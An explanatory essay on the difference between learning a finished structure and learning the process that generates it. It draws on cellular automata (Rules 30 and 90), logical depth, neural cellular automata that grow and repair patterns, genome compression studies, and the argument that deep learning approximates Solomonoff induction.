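# Learning a structure versus learning the process that grows it, and why the difference matters for deep learning

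## A structure and the process that makes it

Learning a structure means acquiring a description of a finished thing, such as a snowflake, an adult animal, a proof or a page of text, while learning a process means acquiring the procedure that produces it. The distinction comes from the study of complex systems. It matters for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, because most of those examples are finished things, and researchers disagree about what a network learns from them. One view is that deep networks handle new cases well because they recover the process that produced their data. Another is that a network's own training history determines what it becomes. A third is that a learner that sees only finished work can end up with the wrong process, or none, because the work does not reveal how it was made.

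The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon drew the distinction in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using a circle as an example. A state description defines a circle as all the points at a given distance from a centre. We can use it to check whether a figure is a circle, but it doesn't explain how to draw one. A process description gives the drawing instructions: hold one arm of a compass still and swing the other until it is back where it began. Blueprints and pictures describe states, while recipes and differential equations describe processes. Simon thought that much of problem solving, and of science, consists in getting from a state description to a process description. He also thought that genes hold something closer to a recipe than to a picture of the animal.

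Following a recipe is easier than inferring the recipe from the result, and the inference is less certain because different recipes can produce the same result. A circle on paper, for example, could come from a compass, a printer or the rim of a cup.

### The length of a description and the time it takes to run

Simon also observed that a description can be shorter than the thing it describes. An array of 64 letters made of repeating blocks can be written in 35 symbols once each block has a name, whereas an array with no repetition has no simpler description than itself. Algorithmic information theory makes this exact by defining an object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, as the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. The choice of computer changes this number by at most a fixed amount because any general-purpose computer can simulate any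 other, as the physicist Charles Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012).

Most objects have no short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given string. Any program that produces the string puts an upper limit on its description length, but proving that no shorter program exists is in general impossible, for the same reason that no program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop.

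A cellular automaton shows how much simpler a structure's description can be than the structure itself. One example starts with an endless row of white cells containing a single black one. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells in two colours allow eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight output colours, and there are 256 such rules. Rule 30 gets its name from its list, 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Under this rule, a new cell is black if either the cell above and to the left is black or at least one of the other two is, but not both. MathWorld's *Rule 30* gives the first rows as 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001.

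A picture of 512 rows by 1,023 cells holds 523,776 bits. Describing how to generate it takes eight bits for the rule, a few for the starting row, and about ten for the number of rows. A stricter count would add the program that applies the rule and exclude the picture's upper corners, which are always white, leaving 262,144 cells. The description would still be far shorter than the picture. Doubling the number of rows makes the picture about four times as large but adds only one bit to the description.

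The rule can also produce what the picture doesn't show, such as row 513 or the pattern that would have grown from two black cells instead of one. If ink covers part of the picture, the rule can restore that part.

Description length ignores how long a program runs, and a short program may run for a very long time. It also ranks a string of coin tosses above a genome of the same length, because nothing is less compressible than noise. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, therefore recommends another measure, logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that prints the object, or of one nearly as short. The definition includes slightly longer programs because a few extra bits sometimes save an enormous amount of time. In the exact version, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed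 by at least s bits. Bennett treats the surplus bits as ad hoc assumptions, so anyone who claims that the object arose faster has to assume s bits' worth of coincidence.

Very regular strings and random strings are both shallow. A short loop can print a million zeros quickly. A program for a million coin tosses has to contain all the results, so it only needs to print them. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the known short programs need a long calculation to produce them, though nobody has proved that a fast short program is impossible. Depth also differs from age. Bennett would not call an old rock deep if little had happened to it and a computer could simulate its ageing in a moment.

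### Two rules of eight bits each

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, by adding the two entries above, except that Rule 90 keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a nested pattern of triangles, and the colour of any cell can be calculated without drawing the rows above it. If the rows are numbered from 0, the cell in row n, i places right of centre, is white when n + i is odd. Otherwise, it is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of n, is odd, where k = (n + i)/2.

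A theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas reduces that to comparing binary digits. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. In row 500, twelve places to the right of the center, k is 256. In binary, 256 is 100000000 and 500 is 111110100, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 257, and its last 1 lines up with a 0, so the cell is white. The work grows only with the number of digits in n, as Natal and Al-saadi (2024) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*.

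Nobody has found a quick formula like this for Rule 30, although its update rule looks similar. With black as 1 and white as 0, Rule 30 adds the three cells above to the product of the middle and right ones, and makes the new cell black if the total is odd. Without the product it would be Rule 150, which produces another nested pattern and has a quick formula. In Rule 30, the column of cells below the starting cell runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) reports that Stephen Wolfram, who introduced these rules, counted 500,025,038 black cells in the first billion and saw no sign of repetition. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes on the order of n² cell updates.

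Wolfram offered $10,000 for answering each of three questions: whether the centre column ever becomes periodic, whether its two colours appear equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. He suspects that the answer to the third is yes, and calls a system computationally irreducible if no method reaches its later states with much less work than running it. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur mathematics site devoted partly to the prizes.

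Two recent papers make partial progress on Rule 30. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, derives direct formulas for diagonals that run parallel to the pattern's right-hand edge. On the eighth diagonal, the colour in row n is the parity of C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16), and it repeats every 32 rows. These diagonals therefore have the kind of direct formula that Rule 90 has. But the centre column crosses to a deeper diagonal with every row, and the periods grow without limit. Each formula must also be found before it can be used, and finding it may take as much work as it saves. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that never changes colour. Rule 90 allows one, because a white centre with a black cell on either side stays white for ever.

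Natal and Al-saadi reduce the work of computing row n from n² to n²/log n by merging several steps of the rule into one step of a wider rule. This speedup has little practical use. They estimate that a version that merges 27 steps would need a 4.5-petabyte table and would have to run for about sixty years before it overtook ordinary optimised code.

Rule 90 and Rule 30 have descriptions of the same length, but as far as anyone can tell, predicting their cells takes very different amounts of computation. Somebody who knows Rule 30 can predict every cell, but has to compute the pattern step by step.

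Recovering the rule from the structure can also be hard. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" when getting from it to a near-shortest program is itself a hard computation. The full Rule 30 picture is not cryptic to a reader who knows that each cell depends on three above it, because the first five rows already contain all eight combinations of three cells and the cell each one produces. Given only the centre column, a reader who thought of trying all 256 rules would soon find a match, but anyone else would have a string that has passed every test of randomness Wolfram has tried on it.

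### From rule to outcome and back

An automaton's rule and starting row determine the whole picture, but many other processes involve chance. The mathematician George Pólya described an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. At each step, you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. After 100 draws the urn holds 102 balls, and the number of red ones can be anything from 1 to 101.

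All 101 results are equally likely. In any particular sequence with k red draws and 100 − k blue ones, the chances of the successive red draws have numerators 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, those of the blue draws have numerators from 1 to 100 − k, and the denominators run from 2 to 101 whatever the order. The sequence therefore has probability k!(100 − k)!/101!. There are 100!/(k!(100 − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of getting k red draws is 1/101 for every k. A fair coin lands heads between 40 and 60 times in about 96 per cent of runs of 100 tosses, but the chance that the number of red draws from the urn lies in that range is only about 21 per cent. Someone who knows the rule completely can work out the spread of outcomes but can tell almost nothing about which of them a particular urn will reach.

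This is a simple case of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the rule and the general conditions. Shuffling the same draws would leave the final count unchanged, but a disturbance has a larger effect the earlier it comes. An extra red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of red from a half to two thirds. Adding the same ball to an evenly balanced urn after ninety draws raises it by about half a percentage point. There are similar effects in evolution. Proteins that do apparently identical jobs in different species differ by several per cent, and Bennett counts such differences among the "frozen accidents" of the genome, outcomes that could as well have gone the other way.

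Different processes can also produce the same structure, so we may not be able to infer the process from the structure. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could come from doubling, which gives 32 next. It could also come from placing points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the regions inside, with no three lines crossing at one spot. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six give 31. The circle starts as one region. Each line adds one region, plus one more for every crossing, and every set of four points produces one crossing, so n points make 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4) regions. For six points, that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

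Counting the regions of a circle and doubling fit the first five terms equally well. Doubling has the shorter description, and it is reasonable to prefer short descriptions. Solomonoff induction builds a general method of prediction on that preference. But if the terms count regions, doubling gets the sixth one wrong. Doubling is then a shortcut solution, a rule that fits the data seen but does not match the process that produced them. More data would expose the error here, but more data does not always help. Rule 86 is the mirror image of Rule 30, so both grow the same centre column forever from a single black cell. No number of cells from that column could show which rule was running, but one cell from the column beside it, in the right row, would.

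### Networks, training and three different processes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. The input goes in as numbers and passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives the output. The activity of the units in the earlier layers is the network's internal representation of the input.

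Gradient descent sets the weights. The simplest case has one weight w, an output equal to w times the input, and one example, in which the input 1 should give 2. The squared error is (w − 2)². At w = 0 its slope is −4, so the error falls as w rises. Each step moves w against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, which takes w from 0 to 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.976, and so on towards 2. Training a large network adjusts all the weights at once in this way, typically starting from random values and using a small batch of examples at each step. The sequence of states the network goes through is its training path.

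A model with two weights can show why the training path might matter. Suppose its output is u × v × input and the target is 2 × input. Every pair of weights whose product is 2 fits perfectly, and the starting values determine which pair training reaches. All these pairs give the same outputs, so in this case the path affects the weights but not the behaviour. In large networks, the path may or may not affect behaviour too.

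Suppose a network receives a row number and a position and has to give the colour of that cell in Rule 90's pattern. It is trained on a random half of the cells in the first 512 rows. Memorisation means reproducing those cells without having a rule that covers new ones. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, here the other half of the same rows. Cells in row 5,000 would be out of distribution, which means they differ in kind from the training data, as longer inputs or new situations can. A table of stored cells would fail on them, and so would any rule that works only in the first 512 rows.

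Even here, a high accuracy score can be misleading. Only 19,683 of the picture's 523,776 cells are black, so a network that always answered "white" would be right 96 per cent of the time without learning anything about how the pattern grows.

People can confuse three things when they claim that a network has learned a process. The first is the source process, which is the process in the world that produced the data, in this example the row-by-row update. The second is training, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights by small amounts. The third is the computation that the trained network carries out on each input, with its weights fixed. For a network that writes text, the source process is people thinking, drafting and crossing out. Training makes many small corrections to the network's predictions of the next word. The trained network then runs some calculation, layer by layer, on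 the passage it is given.

A network's internal steps need not resemble the process that generated its data. A network could give the right colour for every cell of Rule 90 by working through the rows in order, as the source process does, or by comparing binary digits, as Lucas's theorem allows, and we could not tell which from its answers alone. Saying that a network has recovered the source process can therefore mean either that its answers match that process everywhere, including far outside the training data, or that its internal steps also match.

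A network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of steps for row 10 as for row 10 million. This may not be a problem for Rule 90, because the direct method only has to compare a few dozen digits, but no known method for Rule 30 would fit in a fixed number of steps. Wolfram tried to find a neural network that computes the centre column with less work than running the rule, and in 2019 reported no success. That would be expected if Rule 30 is irreducible, but the announcement gives no details of the networks or their training, and a failed search is weak evidence that no such network exists.

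## Embryos and artificial cells that grow a pattern

Wolfram chose his rules and then looked at what they produced. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Michael Levin instead chose a small picture, such as a lizard emoji, and used gradient descent to find a rule that would grow it from a single cell. Levin, a biologist, had suggested using neural networks to study regeneration, the ability of animals such as salamanders to regrow lost parts. In the resulting neural cellular automaton, every cell in a grid runs the same small neural network instead of looking up its next colour in a list of eight entries.

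### Growing a lizard from one cell

Each cell stores 16 numbers. Three give its colour, and a fourth, alpha, indicates whether it belongs to the pattern. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, but during training they can become signals between cells, much like the chemicals that biological cells use. A cell counts as living if its own alpha or a neighbour's is above 0.1. The program resets all other cells to zero at every step, so the pattern can spread only from cells that are already alive.

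The network's input is 48 numbers. They are the 16 numbers in the cell's own state and, for each of these, two estimates of how steeply it changes across the surrounding 3 × 3 block of cells, one horizontally and one vertically. A hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer turn this input into 16 changes, which the cell adds to its state. The first layer has 48 × 128 + 128 parameters and the second has 128 × 16 + 16, for a total of 8,336, and all cells share them. No cell receives its own coordinates or a copy of the picture. At each step about half of the cells, chosen at random, skip the update, because living cells have no common clock.

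Training begins with one living cell in the middle of an otherwise empty 64-by-64 grid. The network runs for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, which is enough to fill a picture 40 cells wide. The program measures the error only after the last step, as the squared difference between the grid and the picture in colour and alpha. It then backpropagates the error through all the steps and adjusts the shared weights by gradient descent.

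The error doesn't depend on what the intermediate stages look like. The lizard is also a drawing, so it has no original growth process for the network to recover. Training finds one of many growth rules that would produce the lizard.

The rule has 8,336 weights, more than the 6,400 numbers needed to store the lizard picture itself (40 by 40 cells with four values each), although the team suspected that the network could be smaller. The rule therefore doesn't compress the picture, and any advantage it has over storing the picture has to lie in what happens after step 96 or after damage.

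In the first experiment, the team let the trained rules keep running. Some patterns died out, some never stopped growing, and a few happened to stay almost the same. During training, the team had checked the pattern only between steps 64 and 96, and rules that produce the same pattern during those steps can behave completely differently afterwards.

The second experiment used earlier end states as new starting points. The team kept a pool of 1,024 grids, each holding a single living cell at first. At every training step, they took 32 grids from the pool, ran the rule on them, corrected the weights and put the results back. Each time, they replaced the worst of the 32 with a fresh single cell so that the rule would keep the ability to grow the lizard from scratch. Early in training the pool filled with incomplete and misshapen lizards, and the rule had to improve those too. The lizard now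 persisted. It had become an attractor, a state to which a system returns from nearby states.

Some of these persistent rules could also repair damage. The team grew patterns for 100 steps and then removed one half or cut a square out of the centre. The lizard regrew well, although its training had included no damage, but other patterns trained with the same settings behaved quite differently. In the third experiment, the team therefore erased a random circle from three of the best grids before each training step. The resulting rules repaired patterns much more reliably, even after rectangular cuts, which had not been part of the training. A rule can thus grow the right pattern without being able to preserve or repair it. The first experiment produced rules that grew the right picture and then destroyed it, and repair became reliable only with training on damaged patterns.

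### What later automata can do

Adjusting a growth rule can change the whole form at once. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, started from a rule with 12,416 weights that grows a blue fish. They froze those weights and trained two small corrections to them, one for width and one for height, using 25 combinations of sizes between 25 and 49 cells. The correction to each table of weights is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so a 96 by 96 table needs 192 new numbers instead of 9,216. Including the second layer, the width and height corrections have 320 numbers each, or 2.6 per cent of the number in the rule. The strength of a correction is proportional to the logarithm of the desired scale, so doubling and halving a dimension use corrections of equal strength and opposite sign.

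The corrections also worked for sizes that had not occurred in training. More surprisingly, they rescaled a lizard and a fire extinguisher, though the team had trained them only on the fish. This is good evidence that the corrections act on growth in general and don't store facts about one picture. However, the transfer depends on the rules for all three pictures being variants of one common set of weights. Hartl and colleagues expect no transfer between rules trained separately, because even two rules that grow the same thing in the same way would probably have incompatible weights. They also looked for a general correction that would let rules regenerate when they otherwise couldn't, but didn't find one.

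Other recent work tests repair. The automaton in *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) grows any of the ten digits from the same single cell in 64 steps, and a label given to the cells determines which digit. After half of its living pixels were deleted at random, a digit recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps. This is an easier test than removing one half in a single piece, because scattered deletion leaves some intact cells almost everywhere. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), repair became less reliable as the hole grew wider. Neighbouring patterns can also disrupt each other. *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports that two patterns seeded close together and run for 1,000 steps are more stable if their cells also carry a number identifying the pattern they belong to.

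Sometimes the data do come from a process of growth. The review *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) describes automata that learned to model how metal solidifies and predicted grain growth beyond their training conditions. Grains grow through contact between neighbouring regions, so the form of the automaton already suits the process. The resemblance is harder to judge for embryos. Few researchers have analysed how trained automata work internally, and *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the comparison with living development without that analysis.

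### What a genome can hold

Animals also grow from one cell, and nearly all their cells share one genome. Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much that genome could contain. DNA has four letters, so each position carries two bits. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 100 million positions, or 200 million bits, and the worm has only 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes 302², or 91,204, bits, so the genome could hold about two thousand copies of it.

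The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the genome at around 10⁹ bits and the wiring of the cortex, with some 10¹⁰ neurons, at 10¹⁵ bits or more. Assuming 3,000 connections per neuron gives a figure of that size, since picking one neuron out of ten billion takes about 33 bits, and 10¹⁰ × 3,000 × 33 is roughly 10¹⁵. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the cortex, or leave much of the wiring to experience, or both. The worm's genome is large enough to hold a full list of its connections, so comparing sizes doesn't rule out any of these possibilities for the worm.

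In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that parts of the genome do not correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building, so they object to the common popular description of the genome as a blueprint. A blueprint also shows what to build without explaining how, and it fixes details that development leaves open, since genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still differ. "Program" wrongly suggests explicit instructions for each stage of growth. Simon's comparison with a recipe is better because an embryo can rely on physics that the genome doesn't specify, just as a cook can rely on chemistry that the recipe doesn't mention. However, Mitchell and Cheney consider the recipe comparison too vague to turn into a mathematical model.

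They propose that the genome encodes a generative model, one that can produce new examples of a kind. They compare this model to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The encoder might reduce a picture of a horse to a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder builds a picture from those numbers. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a probability distribution for each latent variable instead of a single value, and the decoder can turn values drawn from these distributions into pictures of new horses.

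In the biological version, evolution is the encoder and development is the decoder. The latent variables are the DNA sequences that determine what proteins do and how strongly regulatory molecules bind to specific DNA sites. Genes raise or lower one another's activity through this binding, so the binding strengths act like the weights of a neural network. The proposal fits the finding that most traits depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. It also suggests how breeders can still change one trait without changing the average values of the others. A combination of variants may work as a separate control, much as some networks that generate faces have one direction for age and another for expression.

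### Where the comparison is weak

The comparison with an encoder is loose. An encoder takes a particular picture and returns its code, but nothing in biology takes a body and produces a genome for it. Mutation and recombination change genomes, and selection keeps those whose bodies reproduce. This looks more like training a network than encoding a picture, and Mitchell and Cheney use both comparisons. They also point out that an embryo has to build its own decoder. Each new type of cell reads different parts of the DNA and changes which parts later cells can read.

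A more basic objection is that "encoding" is only a metaphor. According to *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction*, even the statement that a gene codes for a protein assumes normal conditions in and around the cell. If factors outside the genome can redirect development without changing the DNA, then the DNA alone doesn't fix the range of possible forms. Mitchell and Cheney partly answer this by noting that the parents' genomes directed the making of the egg's initial proteins and the chemical marks on its DNA. Their answer doesn't account for the influence of the environment.

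Artificial cells can help measure how much a good starting state can contribute. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. One draws a starting pattern, and the other is a cellular automaton that turns this pattern into one of 20 emojis. For comparison, they trained an automaton that receives a code for the target but no starting pattern. Cells in both systems skipped a quarter of their updates during training. When the team later made them skip up to three quarters, the system with starting patterns performed almost as well as before, while the other soon failed. The system with starting patterns also reproduced sets of up to 16 pictures with smaller errors, using about 1,400 weights compared with the other system's 1,500.

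The starting patterns mainly gave the cells information about position, which they would otherwise have had to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Some patterns shared a target emoji's symmetry, but a more powerful drawing network improved the final pictures without making the starting patterns any closer to them. Montero and colleagues had also hoped that the system would reach new, similar pictures more easily, but they call the results of that test "underwhelming".

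### Selection for forms that do not exist yet

A growth process is more useful to a species if small mutations tend to produce workable new bodies. But selection can't favour a process for its future benefits, so it isn't obvious how such a process could evolve. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) offered an explanation in *Facilitated Variation* and tested it with simulated evolution.

In one model, a genome specifies the wiring of a circuit with four inputs and one output. A typical goal was (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is on. Some populations had this goal throughout. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, when one XOR was replaced by an EQ or changed back. EQ means that the two inputs are equal. The goals therefore combined the same kinds of parts in different ways.

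Changing one XOR to EQ reverses the correct output in the 8 of 16 input cases where the other half of the circuit is off. After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could make this switch with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations with a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. In the populations with changing goals, a few positions in the genome had become triggers, where one mutation switched a whole part of the circuit from one function to the other.

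That could be only memory of past goals, so Parter and colleagues also tried goals that neither group had encountered. They mixed the two kinds of population in equal numbers and let them compete. When the new goal had an unfamiliar part in place of a familiar one, descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 70 per cent of runs. On random goals neither group had an advantage. In a second model, which evolved the folded shapes of RNA molecules, changing goals helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not significantly with unfamiliar parts. The advantage therefore extends only to new goals that share the structure of the old ones. However, the adaptable circuits used more components than necessary, and once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits removed the adaptability within a few tens of generations.

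Changing goals are not always enough. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) evolved a simulated network of genes whose activity settles into an adult form. The forms resembled insects with four parts, such as wings and antennae, each in one of two states. That gives 16 forms, or eight if a form and its opposite count as one. Selection favoured three of the eight in turn, over 24 million generations. The team then started the evolved network from random activity many times and counted the forms it produced.

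With a new target every two generations, the network produced only a compromise that matched none of the three. With four million generations between changes, it produced only the first target. With 40,000 generations between changes, it produced all three targets and, less often, three of the other five forms. No rate of change produced all eight. Longer evolution could improve the match with the three past targets while worsening the match with the whole class. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and it shows that a growth process can also memorise.

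Penalizing connections solved the problem. The team defined fitness as b − λc, where b measures how close the adult is to the current target, c is the average absolute strength of the connections between genes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable λ, the network produced all eight forms. Penalizing the square of each strength helped less. The slope of x² shrinks as x approaches zero, so the pressure on weak connections fades, whereas the slope of |x| stays the same and pushes them all the way to zero. The weak connections mostly reflected coincidences among the three targets, such as two parts that happened to appear together.

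This success is partly due to the design of the test. The parts of the insects varied independently, which is exactly when removing connections between them helps. Too large a penalty on connections also erased what the network had learned. The experimenters could tell which penalties worked because they could check the results against all eight forms, which evolution cannot do.

### A small network that wires a larger one

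Shuvaev and colleagues limited the size of the genome directly. Their "genome" is a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. It takes the binary labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between those neurons. Running it on every pair gives all the connections. Training alternates between the two networks. The larger network trains on its task for a while, the small one learns to approximate the resulting weights, and this approximation becomes the larger network's new starting point.

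On handwritten digits, the larger network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. The network it generated classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network. A genome of 613 numbers still gave 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance level, 10 per cent, so the genome had encoded the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent accuracy before further training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

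The compression appears to have extracted something general from photographs, but not from digits. A genome trained on digits didn't help with pictures of clothing, and the network it produced learned them slightly more slowly than one with random weights. A genome trained on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did. When the team transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with directly copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning down. The early layers seem to have held features useful for many kinds of image, and the late layers features specific to the old task.

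The most suggestive result involves a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often led it to tumble on its head or glide on its back. When its network was generated from a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network itself, the cheetah ran normally and adapted faster when the team increased gravity by 50%. Limiting the description length apparently discouraged a shortcut, though the failure with clothing shows that a short description can still be too specific.

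The small network computes each connection separately, in a single pass, with no cells interacting over time, so it doesn't simulate growth. The experiment is therefore evidence about short descriptions but provides little evidence about self-repair. The labels also supplied some structure in advance, since the label for each image pixel contained its coordinates. And the method writes the results of learning back into the genome, which biological inheritance does not do in this way.

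### Development that forgets its history and development that keeps it

The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each of which leads to a different type of cell. Ropes tied to pegs pull the surface into shape from below. The pegs stand for genes, and many genes affect each point of the landscape. A ball pushed a little way up the side of a valley rolls back down. Waddington called this canalisation, meaning that development reaches the same form despite disturbances.

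Each half of a divided flatworm grows back into a whole worm. Hartl and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers scrambled the organs in tadpoles' faces, and the organs moved along unusual routes until the animals had largely normal frog faces. The artificial lizard recovers from a hole in a similar way. Canalisation makes the outcome easy to predict, but it also removes evidence about the past, because two frogs with the same face may have started with very different ones. Canalisation can also go too far. In the experiments by Kouvaris and colleagues, overfitting meant that development was canalised towards the three past targets at the expense of other useful forms.

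Waddington's landscape also allows path dependence. Where a valley divides, a slight push can decide which branch the ball enters, and later even a much harder push may not get it out. A cell has only a limited number of valleys to end up in, whereas the share of red balls in Pólya's urn can settle at any value.

Flatworms show both effects in one animal. Biologists can alter a worm so that it regenerates with two heads. If they cut up that worm in plain water, without further treatment, the pieces also grow into two-headed worms. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* attributes this to a physiological circuit that stores the body's target form outside the DNA. Regeneration is canalised in both normal and two-headed worms, since each restores its own form after a cut, but the worm's history determines which form that is. To predict how many heads a piece will grow, a biologist would therefore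 need to know the worm's history or the circuit's current state, as well as the genome.

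## The case that networks recover the process behind their data

A two-headed flatworm keeps its form because of its history. If deep networks were similar, knowing all of a network's training data wouldn't be enough to predict what the network would become. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) gives history a much smaller role. He argues that training works as a search for a simple program that explains the data, so many different training paths should lead to similar results. In computer science, "program synthesis" means searching for a program that does a required job. Furman presents his view as an unproven hypothesis that many researchers at leading AI companies already hold in some form.

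### Networks with room to memorise

Statistics textbooks have long warned against models with too many parameters. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, shows why by fitting curves to five points. A polynomial with two parameters misses the trend, one with five captures it, and one with 50 swings wildly between the points. But a neural network with about 4,000 parameters fits a smooth curve through the same five points on every run. The network can also produce wild curves, and does so when Mingard adds points that no smooth curve could pass through.

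Zhang and colleagues showed the same thing with photographs in 2017. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, and it did well on new photographs. Then they gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It learned the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the real labels too, so its size and settings don't explain why it generalised from them.

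Furman's explanation is that real labels follow from a fairly short program, and training favours short programs. No short program produces random labels, so the network has to store them one by one.

### The ideal that nobody can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that favours short programs in an exact sense. Imagine that coin tosses supply the bits of a program for a general-purpose computer. Any particular program p, with a length of |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). The probability that the computer prints a string f is then

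P(f) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print f.

No program may be the beginning of another, so the total cannot exceed 1. The shortest program contributes the largest term, and P(f) is at most a constant factor larger than 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the description length of f. Solomonoff induction discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest using these weights.

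The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits both doubling and the maximum number of regions made by drawing chords between points on a circle. Suppose the shortest program for doubling is 20 bits long and the shortest for counting regions is 50. Doubling then starts with odds of 2³⁰ (about a billion) to one, so the method predicts 32. If the next term is 31, that rules out doubling, and the method immediately switches to the regions program.

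The method also has a guaranteed limit on its total surprise, defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the data. If a 50-bit program produces the data, the method gave them a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰ from the start, so its total surprise cannot exceed 50 bits, even if the sequence runs to a million terms. The guarantee covers any sequence that a program can produce, but it is weak if the shortest program is about as long as the data.

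Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Even with a time limit on each program, there are too many to try. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number. Gradient descent tries far fewer programs, so if it finds similar solutions, it must find them another way.

### Why simple functions fill more of the weight space

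Furman's argument first requires that data from the world have compact explanations. He appeals to the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. The thesis implies that the world is computable, but a computable process could still have an enormously long description.

Better evidence comes from how hard it would be to learn arbitrary functions. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs with an error of ε, a continuous method needs on the order of ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With r = 2 and an error of 0.1, ten inputs require about 100,000 numbers, and a hundred inputs require about 10⁵⁰. Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs, yet networks with millions of weights classify photographs well. The functions we want networks to learn must therefore be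 very unusual.

Furman suggests that they are unusual because they combine simple, reusable parts. For example, researchers who traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, found that its car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. Some other kind of regularity might also make learning feasible, so this step of the argument is plausible but not proved.

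In the earlier model with two weights, the output is u × v × input. If u and v are chosen at random between −3 and 3 and the input is 1, the output is about five times as likely to fall within 0.01 of 0 as within 0.01 of 2. An output near 0 only requires one weight to be small, which leaves the other almost free, while an output near 2 requires v to be close to 2/u. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the ratio rises to about eight. Simple functions should have a similar advantage in a large network, because they leave many weights free to vary.

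*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, compares these free weights to unused bits in a program. Of all 100-bit programs, 2⁸⁰ begin with the 20-bit program for doubling and ignore the rest, while 2⁵⁰ begin with the 50-bit program for counting regions. A randomly chosen 100-bit program is therefore 2³⁰ times as likely to be one that doubles as one that counts regions, the same ratio that Solomonoff's formula gives. If a network can act as a rough general-purpose computer with limited running time, with its weights as the program, then choosing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data would approximate Solomonoff induction. Lucius calls the result a "bargain bin" version and warns that the argument isn't rigorous.

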